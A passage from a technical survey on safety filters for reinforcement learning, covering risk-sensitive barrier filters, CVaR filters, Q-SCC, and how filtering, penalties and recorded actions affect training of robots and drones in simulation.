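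The condition limits the chance of leaving the set, and the proof takes only a few steps. If h(x⁺) is negative, exp(−βh(x⁺)) is greater than 1. Otherwise it is still positive. Its average is therefore at least the probability of leaving:

P(h(x⁺) < 0) ≤ E[exp(−βh(x⁺))].

By the definition of entropic risk, the right side equals exp(βR_β[−h(x⁺)]). The filter's condition keeps this at or below

exp(−β(αh(x) + ε)).

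Since h(x) is never negative inside the set, the risk of leaving in one step is at most exp(−βε) from anywhere in it. To stay inside for K steps, the agent has to survive each of them in turn. Multiplying the survival probabilities gives an upper bound on the chance of leaving at some point:

δ = 1 − (1 − exp(−β(αh(x₀) + ε))) · (1 − exp(−βε))^(K−1).

An agent that starts at the edge has h(x₀) = 0. With ε = 0.5, the bound is:

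| Steps | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| 100 | 49% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 36% |

Doubling β makes the 100-step bound about 100 times smaller. Starting deeper inside the set helps much less, because it improves only the first factor. The formula treats every later step as if the agent were back at the edge, so it can greatly overstate the risk for an agent that stays well inside.

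The bound also approaches 100% as the run gets longer, for any fixed β and ε. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues note in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* that unbounded noise makes this partly unavoidable.

Multiplying the probabilities makes sense for noise that is new at every step, but it fits model errors less well, because a wrong estimate of the brakes stays wrong for the whole drive. Lederer and colleagues treat model errors separately, for disturbances with a known limit. They cover the safe set with a grid of test states and add up the probabilities that the true model behaves badly at each one. Known limits on how fast the dynamics and V can change extend the guarantee to the states in between. The guarantee holds for any number of steps because the model is uncertain but fixed. However, the number of grid points can grow exponentially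 with the number of state variables.

### Why β can't be raised at will

A larger β makes the condition harder to meet, although a very large β seems best from the table. Suppose the agent is at the edge and its best action gives a normally distributed next barrier value with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The cautious estimate is then 2 − β · 0.5²/2, or 2 − β/8.

| β | Cautious estimate | Passes with ε = 0.5? | Largest ε that passes | One-step bound with that ε |
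|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.25% |
| 8 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.034% |
| 12 | 0.5 | Just | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| 20 | −0.5 | No | None | None |

No action satisfies the condition with ε = 0.5 when β is above 12, or with any positive ε when β is above 16. Lederer and colleagues describe such a controller as "too phobic to act", and researchers in risk-sensitive control call the effect neurotic breakdown. The best guarantee in this example comes from a moderate value, β = 8. Designers therefore have to choose β and the margin together. Lederer and colleagues suggest searching for the pair with the lowest bound that the backup policy can still satisfy.

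Even the best bound in this example is about ten times the true chance of a negative barrier value, which is about 0.003%. With a very small β, nearly everything passes, but the guarantee is almost worthless. For the robot in cell 3, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 guarantee only that the chance of leaving in one step is at most 95%.

Programs usually estimate the average inside the risk measure from a limited number of simulated outcomes, which may not include any bad ones. If the risky manoeuvre from the first table causes damage one time in ten, five samples will contain no damage 59% of the time. The estimated risk is then zero for every β, because a high β only gives more weight to bad outcomes that are already in the sample.

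### Caution in the right direction

Designers could also add caution by shrinking the safe set, but that ignores where the uncertainty comes from. Lederer and colleagues show the difference with a simulated vehicle that must drive around a circular obstacle. An unknown influence can shift the vehicle up or down, but not left or right.

Tightening the threshold ξ from 48.8 to 15 kept the vehicle well away from the obstacle on all sides. With entropic risk at β = 10 instead, the vehicle kept its distance above and below the obstacle but could still pass close to its left and right sides. There, a vertical shift moves the vehicle along the obstacle's edge and hardly changes V, so the measured risk stays low.

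They also tested the filter on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot with six powered joints. The reward favoured running fast, while the safety rule set a maximum speed of 2. The robot's body mass was uncertain, and the filter estimated risk from 100 simulated robots with different masses.

Raising β reduced both violations and reward, while raising ξ increased both. A predictive safety filter with a ten-step horizon had about as few violations as the most cautious risk-sensitive settings but earned less reward. Lederer and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the filter's harder planning problem, which their program couldn't solve as well.

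The comparison used only five random seeds and 100 time steps for each setting. The program also treated the safety condition as a heavy penalty rather than a strict limit, so that the robot could recover after a violation. The theorem assumes that the condition holds at every step, so it doesn't cover these runs. In the 2023 experiments, the most permissive settings produced about as many violations as using no filter, and still reduced reward considerably. Lederer and colleagues infer that the filter at least reduced how far the robot exceeded the limit.

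### Teams that can't coordinate their actions

When several robots share a space, the safety of one robot's action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The 2025 filter by Lederer and colleagues is designed for teams in which each agent knows the full current state but can't find out what the others are about to do.

Each agent first looks for an action that satisfies the risk condition whatever the other agents do. If any agent finds and takes such an action, the condition holds for the whole team. Near the edge of the safe set, though, there may be no such action.

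In that case the agent stays close to a known safe policy. This policy satisfies the risk condition with some slack, because it meets stricter values ᾱ and ε̄ than the filter requires. The slack is

Δ(x) = (ᾱ − α)h(x) + ε̄ − ε,

and each of the M agents may use an equal share of it:

distance between its action and the safe policy's action ≤ Δ(x) / (M · L).

L is the most that the barrier value can change when an agent's action changes by one unit. PI-SRL's distance test had no such constant to link its threshold to safety. If the slack is 0.2, L is 2 and there are two agents, each agent may depart from the safe action by up to 0.05. Each departure lowers the next barrier value by at most 0.1, so together they lower it by at most 0.2, which equals the slack. With four agents, the permitted distance falls to 0.025.

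The agents don't need to agree on which rule to use. It is enough for one of them to find an action that works against all the others, and if none does, they all stay close to the safe policy. L can be hard to determine, but if it is unknown, the agents can copy the safe policy exactly.

Lederer and colleagues first simulated two agents pulling a mass between them on springs. The target position was 1.75, and no part of the system was allowed beyond 2. Without a filter, the agents overshot and repeatedly exceeded the limit. The filter slowed them down and kept them within the limit with high probability. It needed the second rule mainly near the edge, and it performed about as well as a central filter that chose all the actions together.

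In the other test, two to four agents moved towards the same point and had to stay at least 0.2 apart. Violations fell as β rose for every team size. Raising β hardly affected how close two or three agents got to the target, but four agents ended up further from it.

The formal guarantee provides almost no assurance for these runs. Lederer and colleagues set ε to 0, which makes exp(−βε) equal to 1, so the upper bound on the probability of leaving the set is 100% for any run of two or more steps. They also estimated each average from only five samples and tuned the permitted distance of 0.05 by hand. The method is limited to small teams because every agent needs the full state, and searching over the other agents' actions takes rapidly more computation as agents are added.

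### Conditional value at risk in a crowd

Crowds call for a different kind of caution, because a person usually walks straight ahead but occasionally swerves. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, use a barrier function h that measures how far the robot is from each moving obstacle. The usual barrier condition requires

H = dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Since the obstacle's motion is uncertain, H is uncertain too, and the filter requires its CVaR to be zero or more. If H is normally distributed, its CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. The mean must be at least that far above zero, so the probability that H is negative is at most about 2%. This is stricter than limiting that probability to 5%, because CVaR also depends on how bad the worst cases are.

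Wang and colleagues use a mixture to describe the motion of an obstacle that might swerve, since that motion doesn't follow a single normal distribution. The obstacle moves straight ahead with probability 0.6, and to the left or right with probability 0.2 each. They apply the condition to each possibility separately. Each one gives a linear limit on the robot's action, so the filter can find the nearest permitted action quickly.

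How cautious the robot should be depends on the situation, so a learned policy proposes an action and also sets the CVaR fraction and an extra safety distance for each nearby obstacle. The filter is differentiable, hence the name DiffCVaR, so the training program can calculate how a small change in any of these choices would alter the executed action.

In simulation, the robot had to cross a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 obstacles that made no effort to avoid it.

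| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR filter with a fixed risk level, no learning | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Learned policy, no filter | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| Learned policy, CVaR filter added afterwards | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| BarrierNet, a trained filter that ignores uncertainty | 83.2% | 16.2% |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |

With 30 obstacles, more than in training, DiffCVaR still reached the goal in 88.2% of runs, while the learned policy with a filter added afterwards reached it in 48.2%. Wang and colleagues then went back to 20 obstacles to test which of the learned settings mattered. Success fell to 92.0% with fixed risk levels and to 85.4% with a fixed safety distance, so the adjustable distance contributed more than the adjustable risk.

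These results are much stronger than the paper's guarantee. Each decision had a total risk budget of 0.5, shared among the three nearest obstacles. Even with the tighter of the paper's two bounds, this guarantees only about an 80% chance of safety per decision. Over a seven-second run of 70 decisions, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is less than one in a million. The simulator also gave the filter the exact probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to predict. When no action met the condition, the filter relaxed it.

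### Blending the agent's action with a safe one

Esmaeili and colleagues use a simpler correction for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state variables and actions plus normally distributed noise. They start from an admissible set, which corresponds to the constraint set, and look for a large subset in which a controller can keep the state with high probability. They design this controller directly from recorded data, without first estimating a full model. They choose the controller that minimises the variation that noise causes in the next state, because less variation makes the state less likely to leave the subset.

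If the agent's action fails the probability test, the filter executes the blend

φ · safe action + (1 − φ) · agent's action,

with the smallest φ between 0 and 1 that passes. Take the earlier car that was allowed to hold its speed but not to accelerate. If the agent proposes 2 m/s² and the safe controller proposes −5, then φ = 2/7 gives zero acceleration, the same result as projection. With several action variables, the blend may be further from the agent's choice than the nearest permitted action, but the filter has only one number to find.

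Blending requires an estimate of how strongly actions affect the state, and uncertainty in that estimate widens the margin. The margin is wide even without that uncertainty. For a single limit with an accepted risk of 10%, the method keeps the expected next state three standard deviations inside the edge, although 1.28 would be enough if the noise were normally distributed.

In a simulated system with two state variables, Esmaeili and colleagues ran each controller 100 times with different noise.

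| Controller | Average cost | Runs that stayed in the admissible set |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-minimising controller alone | 136,270 | 0 of 100 |
| Safe controller alone | 137,360 | 100 of 100 |
| Blend | 136,520 | 100 of 100 |

The blend's cost was less than 0.2% higher than the unsafe controller's. The blend also kept a simulated car within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane at 100 km/h, while the cost-minimising controller let the car drift further. Both tests used linear models, and extending the method to nonlinear systems remains future work.

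### Survival as a growth rate

All the methods covered so far need a model, a distribution over models, or data recorded in advance. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, November 2026) presents *Q-SCC*, an algorithm that needs only the safe set and the ability to try actions. It is designed for systems with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities.

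The control has two parts. A regular controller chooses an action u to complete the task at low average cost. An emergency controller chooses an action v to keep the agent in the safe set for as long as possible. The two actions take effect together at every step.

To define "as long as possible", Lin and colleagues look at the transition probabilities between safe states only. Suppose there are two safe states and both controllers follow fixed policies:

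| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | Out of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The restricted matrix P⁰ has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7). The second row adds up to 0.9 because the agent leaves the set from state 2 with probability 0.1. Multiplying a column of ones by this matrix n times gives the probability of staying in the set for n steps from each state. After two steps, this probability is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.99 from state 1 and 0.2 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.83 from state 2.

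| Steps | Survival from state 1 | Survival from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 83% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 5.2% |

In the long run, each further step multiplies the survival probability by the same factor Λ, whichever state the agent started from. This factor is the matrix's leading eigenvalue, the larger solution of

(0.9 − Λ)(0.7 − Λ) − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0,

which is Λ = 0.8 + √0.03 ≈ 0.973. The agent therefore loses about 2.7% of its remaining chance of survival at each step. A membership test would accept both states, and even a one-step check would find no danger in state 1.

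### From survival to exponential risk

The emergency controller's aim is to maximise Λ. To turn this into a problem that reinforcement learning can solve, let d(i) be the probability of staying in the safe set for one step from state i. In the example, d is 1 for state 1 and 0.9 for state 2. Dividing each row of P⁰ by its d gives a new matrix P* whose rows add up to 1:

P*: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.222, 0.778).

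This describes an imaginary system that never leaves the safe set. Now define c(i) = log d(i), which is 0 for state 1 and −0.105 for state 2. Each probability in P⁰ equals the one in P* times exp(c(i)). The probability of any safe path is therefore its probability in the imaginary system times exp(c(x₀) + c(x₁) + … + c(xₙ₋₁)). Adding up all the safe paths gives

P(survive n steps) = E*[exp(c(x₀) + … + c(xₙ₋₁))],

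where E* is the average in the imaginary system. Taking the logarithm of both sides, dividing by n and letting n grow gives

log Λ = lim (1/n) · log E*[exp(c(x₀) + … + c(xₙ₋₁))].

Apart from the division by n, the right side is the entropic risk of the sum of the c values, with β = 1. The formula gives the survival rate exactly. The way probabilities multiply fixes β at 1, so designers can't use it to add caution as they can in the filters by Lederer and colleagues.

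An ordinary average of c would make the survival factor too low. The imaginary system spends about 31% of its time in state 2, so the average is −0.033, which gives a survival factor of 0.968 instead of 0.973. Runs that spend less time in state 2 are more likely to survive, and the exponential gives them more weight, while the ordinary average does not.

### How Q-SCC learns

The emergency controller keeps a table Q(i, u, v) that scores each pair of actions in each safe state. After every move, the algorithm nudges the entry towards a target:

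target = (best worst-case score in the next state) / Q(i₀, u₀, v₀) if the next state is safe, and 0 if it is not.

The best worst-case score is max over v of min over u of Q. The emergency controller is therefore designed for the case where the regular controller takes the most dangerous action, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions. The entry Q(i₀, u₀, v₀) is a fixed reference that keeps the scores from drifting, and it converges to the best achievable Λ. If an entry is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, one move out of the safe set lowers it to 0.81.

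The regular controller learns more slowly, so the emergency controller has nearly settled each time the regular one updates. The regular controller minimises the average task cost under adjusted transition probabilities that describe runs that survive indefinitely. In the two-state example, these probabilities are (0.925, 0.075) and (0.281, 0.719), which shift the agent towards the safer state 1. Under this adjustment, the regular controller is not penalised for dangerous actions, so safety depends entirely on the emergency controller.

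Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency scores converge to the correct values with probability 1. They assume that, under any policies, the agent can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the set, and that it doesn't cycle through the states with a fixed period. They also assume that every combination of state and actions has some chance of keeping the agent in the set, and that the agent keeps trying every combination.

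If some emergency policy keeps the agent in the set for certain, whatever the regular controller does, then the best Λ is 1, and the policy that Q-SCC converges to will also keep the agent there forever. A reference entry that settles below 1 indicates that no emergency policy can guarantee that the agent stays in the set.

The guarantee covers only the final policy, in the limit of endless training and with exploration switched off. During training, the agent has to keep trying every action, including those that take it out of the safe set. Whenever it leaves the set, the training program puts it back in a safe state, which is easy only in a simulator.

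### Two tests of Q-SCC

Lin and colleagues tested Q-SCC in two simulated tasks. In GridWorld, an agent had to cross a 5-by-5 grid whose middle column contained three hazardous cells. CarGoal, a simplified version of a standard driving task, had 169 safe states and eight hazardous discs that formed a barrier between the car and its goal.

In both tasks, the emergency controller chose between two modes, Normal and Shield. In Normal mode, the GridWorld agent moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slipped or stayed put. Shield mode lowered that probability to 0.6 but held the agent in place whenever a move would have taken it into a hazard.

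In a cell beside a hazard, the most dangerous regular action is to move straight into the hazard. For that action, the agent stays safe with probability 0.3 in Normal mode and 1 in Shield mode, so the emergency controller learns to choose Shield. Away from the hazards, both modes are equally safe, and the controller stays in its current mode.

Training lasted 150,000 steps in GridWorld and 300,000 in CarGoal, with 100 random seeds for each. Lin and colleagues then calculated how likely each final policy was to enter an unsafe state within 60 decisions. For Q-SCC the probability was zero in both tasks. Two earlier algorithms, RCRL and RESPO, could also use Shield, but they had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

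Q-SCC's zero violations are less impressive because the simulator supplied Shield, an action that blocks every unsafe move. A controller that always chose Shield would also have had no violations, without learning anything. Q-SCC learned when to use Shield, but didn't have to work out how to block unsafe moves itself. On a real car, someone would have to build the equivalent of Shield, which would require much of the knowledge about transitions that Q-SCC is meant to do without.

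CarGoal also falls outside the theorem, which assumes that the agent can get from every safe state to every other one. The car can't, so the CarGoal result is purely experimental. GridWorld meets the assumption because random slips make every safe cell reachable from every other.

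## Training the agent with the filter in place

Designers usually finish the filter before the task policy starts to learn. They can then run it throughout training or attach it only after training. If they run it during training, they must choose whether the agent learns from the action it proposed or the one the filter executed, and whether to penalise the agent for interventions. They must also decide whether to keep the filter at deployment.

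### During training or only afterwards

An agent that trains without a filter learns with none of its actions blocked. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone this way to fly a figure-eight, and it broke the safety limits in 82.8% of its training steps. When they attached a filter after training, its average return fell from 222 to 200. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the figure-eight ran slightly outside the limits, but the best agent trained with the filter earned 214.

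A filter attached late can also cause chattering. The agent keeps choosing actions that would cross the boundary and the filter keeps overriding them, so the controls jerk back and forth. For example, the car near the wall alternates between hard braking and acceleration.

An agent that trains with the filter learns under the same conditions in which it will later operate. If the filter is sound and every episode starts in a safe state, training causes no failures, and the agent spends no time exploring states it will never be allowed to enter. Krasowski and colleagues found in their benchmark that filtered agents earned more reward than unfiltered ones early in training and converged about as fast or faster. They add that an unfiltered agent may sometimes learn more about its environment because it observes the effects of unsafe actions.

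### One transition, two records

Reinforcement learning programs store experience as transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. When a filter changes the action, the program can store either the action the agent proposed or the one the filter substituted.

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, and the agent's reward for each half-second step is the number of metres the car covers. The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², but the filter makes the car hold its speed.

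| Record | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 50 m, 20 m/s | +2 | 40 m, 20 m/s | 10 |
| Executed action | 50 m, 20 m/s | 0 | 40 m, 20 m/s | 10 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 50 m, 20 m/s | +2 | 40 m, 20 m/s | 8 |

The penalty here is half the squared size of the correction, or 0.5 · 2² = 2.

The agent treats the filter as part of its environment, like the road or the brakes. With the filter in place, proposing +2 in this state always has the result shown, so the record of the proposed action is correct, even though actually accelerating would have left the car at 39.75 metres and 21 m/s.

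The record of the executed action describes the physics correctly. The agent learns from it what holding speed does in the unfiltered world, but not what happens when it proposes +2. A program can also store two records, one with the executed action and one with the penalised proposal.

### Which algorithms suit which record

On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), update a policy from actions that the same policy has just sampled. They need the proposed action. To see why, suppose the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. After each step, the algorithm shifts the mean in proportion to

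A · (a − μ) / σ²,

where a is the recorded action and A, the advantage, says how much better the step turned out than expected. If all actions are equally good, the shifts cancel out, because the policy samples above and below its mean equally often.

Now suppose the filter replaces every positive acceleration with 0 and the program records the executed action. Almost every record then contains a = 0, which makes (a − μ)/σ² equal to −4, so the shifts no longer cancel. If a step turns out slightly worse than expected, A is negative and the mean moves up, further into the forbidden range, even though the action that led to the worse result was holding speed.

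Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can use either record. Q-learning, the simplest of them, estimates a value Q for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) points out that the executed action still creates a problem here. Suppose the car is now rewarded for a comfortable ride. If it holds its speed, it will have to brake fully all the way to the wall, so braking gently now is better.

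| Action | True value under the filter | Learned from executed actions | Learned from proposed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hold speed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5 (the filter holds speed) | 9 (a guess) | 5 |

An agent that learns from executed actions has no data on acceleration in this state, because the filter never lets the car accelerate there. If its network estimates the value of acceleration at 9, the agent proposes it, the filter projects this to holding speed, and the car gets 5 when it could have had 8. The estimate is never corrected. Gros and colleagues solve this by searching for the highest value among only the permitted actions, both when the agent acts and when it computes its learning targets. An agent that learns from proposed actions learns that proposing acceleration is worth only 5.

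Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of recording actions for training on their simulated drone, averaging results over five learning algorithms. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and outperformed the average unfiltered agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with random replacement, especially with PPO. A random substitute is usually further from what the policy would have chosen, so it is poorly suited to an on-policy update. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

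Masking mostly avoids the choice. With a finite list of actions, the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

### When many proposals have the same result

Recording the proposed action also has a weakness, because the agent can't always tell which rejected proposal was closest to being acceptable. At 50 metres, for example, the filter replaces accelerations of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² with the same action, so all three earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and examines how it affects two ways of building a projection filter into training.

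Designers can leave the filter in the environment, as above, or make it the last layer of the policy network. Projection is usually differentiable, so in the second case the training program can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would alter the executed action and use this to update the policy.

The best achievable return is the same in both designs, and some algorithms also make identical updates in both. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which samples its actions at random and learns only the value of states.

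The designs differ for algorithms such as TD3, which chooses its action deterministically and improves it by following the slope of a learned value function, the critic. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic is flat across the forbidden accelerations, so the policy has no slope to follow there. In practice the critic is imperfect, and its small slopes are often enough to keep the policy changing.

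When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient loses information whenever the filter caps an action. Suppose the agent controls steering and acceleration, the filter reduces the proposed acceleration to 0, and the critic's slopes are 0.3 for steering and 1.2 for acceleration. A small change to the proposed acceleration leaves the executed acceleration at 0, so only the steering slope reaches the agent. Gros and colleagues derived this as the correct gradient for a projected policy, but it can't teach the agent to propose a lower acceleration.

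Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs each. With TD3, the filter in the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were nearly equal. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

Penalties restore the missing slope, since a proposal of 2 m/s² now receives a larger penalty than one of 0.5 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward when the filter was in the environment, and tried two methods when it was inside the policy. In the first, they added the squared correction directly to the training loss. This term accounts only for the current step and can move proposals only as far as the edge of the permitted range. In the second, they trained another critic to predict all future penalties, which can also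 move the policy away from the edge.

The second critic did better on the pendulum, the drone and the energy system, while the direct penalty did better in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles. With the better remedy for each task, the filter inside the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The filter in the environment with a penalty is therefore the sensible starting point for most designers. The penalty's weight still needs tuning, because a large weight made the results much worse on the pendulum. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights and compared the methods using the best weight for each.

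### The filtered decision process and its theorem

These difficulties concern how an agent learns. Oh and colleagues ask whether the filter also limits what the agent can achieve in the end. They define a filtered decision process, whose states are those in the maximal safe set and whose transitions and rewards are

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)),  r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

When the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter executes φ(s, a). The agent may propose any action, and the process responds as if the agent had proposed φ(s, a).

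The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that overrides only unsafe actions. It doesn't matter which safe action the filter substitutes. The theorem also assumes that:

- every training episode starts in the maximal safe set;
- the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time;
- the rewards are bounded.

Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever actions it proposes. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered process, the policy combined with its filter achieves a return within ε of that of the best safe policy in the real environment.

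The proof of safety is short, because the filter executes only actions that keep the agent in the set. Convergence follows because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards. For the return, Oh and colleagues compare two equations. The best value in the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

and the best value that a safe policy can reach satisfies

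V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

The filter maps the full list of actions onto exactly the safe ones, so both maxima cover the same outcomes. In the comfort example, the filtered car chooses among values of 8, 5 and 5, and a car restricted to safe actions chooses between 8 and 5. The repeated 5 doesn't change the maximum. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

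The theorem doesn't cover how quickly an agent converges. Action aliasing can slow or stall learning, and many algorithms that use neural networks have no convergence proof to carry over to training with the filter. The filter also has to stay in place at deployment, and with a smaller safe set, the comparison covers only policies that stay inside that set.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheeled robot car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. Goal was the drive past pillars described earlier. In Circle, the car had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The agents trained with soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle, with five random seeds for each method.

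One filter used a learned value function. The other checked each proposal with a simulated rollout, in which a learned fallback policy had up to 100 steps to bring the car almost to a stop.

| Method | Violations during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation filter | 0 in both tasks | Equal to the unfiltered agent's in Goal, clearly higher in Circle |
| Value filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About equal to the unfiltered agent's in both |
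| No filter, episode ends at a violation | More than with either filter | The standard for comparison |

The simulation filter also made learning much faster in Circle. Driving faster there earns more reward but makes hitting the wall more likely, so an unfiltered agent wastes many attempts. In Goal, the direct route often avoids the pillars anyway, and the filter sped up learning less.

The zero count covers only the task policy's training. The learned fallback policy had already trained in the simulator for two million steps, 20 times as long as the task policy trained in Goal. Doing the same for a real car would require a simulator good enough for that stage. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the results show that the method can work with approximate filters, but they don't test the theorem itself.

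Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that filtering limits what a policy can achieve, and list a paper by Gros and colleagues among those that reported harm. The two results are compatible. Gros and colleagues showed that projection can make the learned policy suboptimal if the learning rule ignores it, and gave corrections. Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the filter as part of the environment, so the agent's data already include the filter's effects. Filters can still do harm if designers add them late, record the wrong action or make them too strict.

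### Penalties and resets on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separated the effects of several training choices. Their simulated drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds while receiving 50 commands per second. The maximum return was 250. The agents learned with PPO, and a predictive safety filter planned 20 steps ahead. After training, each agent flew from 100 starting states.

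They made three changes to ordinary training. First, they filtered the agent's actions and recorded the actions it had proposed. Second, they subtracted α times the squared correction from the reward. Third, they drew each episode's starting state at random and discarded any from which the filter could not find a safe plan, since a drone can start within its limits and still be unable to stay within them.

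The unfiltered agents in the table received a fixed penalty β for each step in which they violated a limit. Jerkiness measures how quickly the commands changed with the filter on.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Unfiltered, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
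| Unfiltered, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Filtering almost eliminated violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the filter treated the limits as soft constraints so that it could always find a plan. None of the trained agents broke a limit in the test flights with the filter on.

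The gains in return are much less certain. The best filtered agent beat the best unfiltered one by about 4 points, but the returns of both varied by about 14 points. Chattering fell as either penalty grew, even for agents that had never trained with a filter. The agent with the highest return (α = 1) was jerkier than the unfiltered agent with β = 0.1. Penalties therefore seem to reduce chattering more than filtering alone does.

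With all three changes and α = 1, the agent reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps ordinary training needed. It passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps, but each step took five times as long to compute, so in a simulator it would take about twice as long to pass 200. On a real drone, where flight time is expensive, needing fewer steps would matter more.

The team also flew a real Crazyflie along a simpler figure-eight, with a maximum return of 375. All the agents had trained in simulation.

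| Training | Return | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| Unfiltered, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

Filtered training raised the return by 20% compared with an agent that had learned nothing about the limits. It raised the return by only about 1% compared with an agent penalized for its violations, and made the flight jerkier than that agent's. The main advantage of filtering during training is thus that the training itself is safer, which matters most when an agent has to learn on real hardware.

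### What a penalty does to the best policy

With a perfect filter, penalizing interventions doesn't change the highest task reward the agent can earn, even though it gives the agent a second objective. Any policy that proposes one action in each state can be changed to propose the action the filter would have executed. The new policy visits the same states and earns the same task reward, but the filter never has to correct it, so it incurs no penalty.

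This argument fails for an agent that still explores at random. If the best action lies on the edge of the permitted range and the agent aims for it, random variation puts about half of its proposals outside the range. The agent can reduce its penalty by aiming further inside, and a heavier penalty makes it aim further inside still. That may be why the drone's return fell to 202 with α = 100. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that an agent can exploit a badly chosen penalty, or learn to avoid interventions without learning the task.

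### Learning to do without the filter

In principle, an agent that learns never to propose an unsafe action no longer needs the filter. *Learn with Imagination* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) works towards this with an algorithm called S-3PO. A monitor keeps exploration safe, and the agent is penalized for violations that would have happened without the monitor. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It filters the training runs with a control barrier function, rewards safer actions, and then runs the finished policy without a filter. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs.

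Such demonstrations can't replace the filter's guarantee. In the drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, every agent broke the limits with the filter off, although agents with larger penalties did so less often.

### Training a filter and a policy together

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, keep the filter and take safety out of the reward altogether. Their method trains three parts: a critic that predicts the worst harm still to come after an action, a filter network that corrects the agent's proposals, and a task policy that sees only the task reward. The filter network learns to minimise

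‖executed − proposed‖² + λ · max{0, Q(s, executed) + δ}.

Q is the predicted worst harm, which is positive if the agent will violate a limit, and δ is a safety margin. The weight λ grows during training, so safety gradually takes priority over keeping corrections small. If some action is safe, the network outputs one close to the proposed action. If no action is safe, the second term favours the one with the least predicted harm, so the system needs no separate emergency controller.

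PPO trains the task policy with the filter in place, using the actions the policy proposes. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies without the filter and added it afterwards. On a version of the Circle task, these policies had an average return of 9.0, compared with 19.2 when the filter was in place during training, and 98.4% of their runs were safe, compared with 100%.

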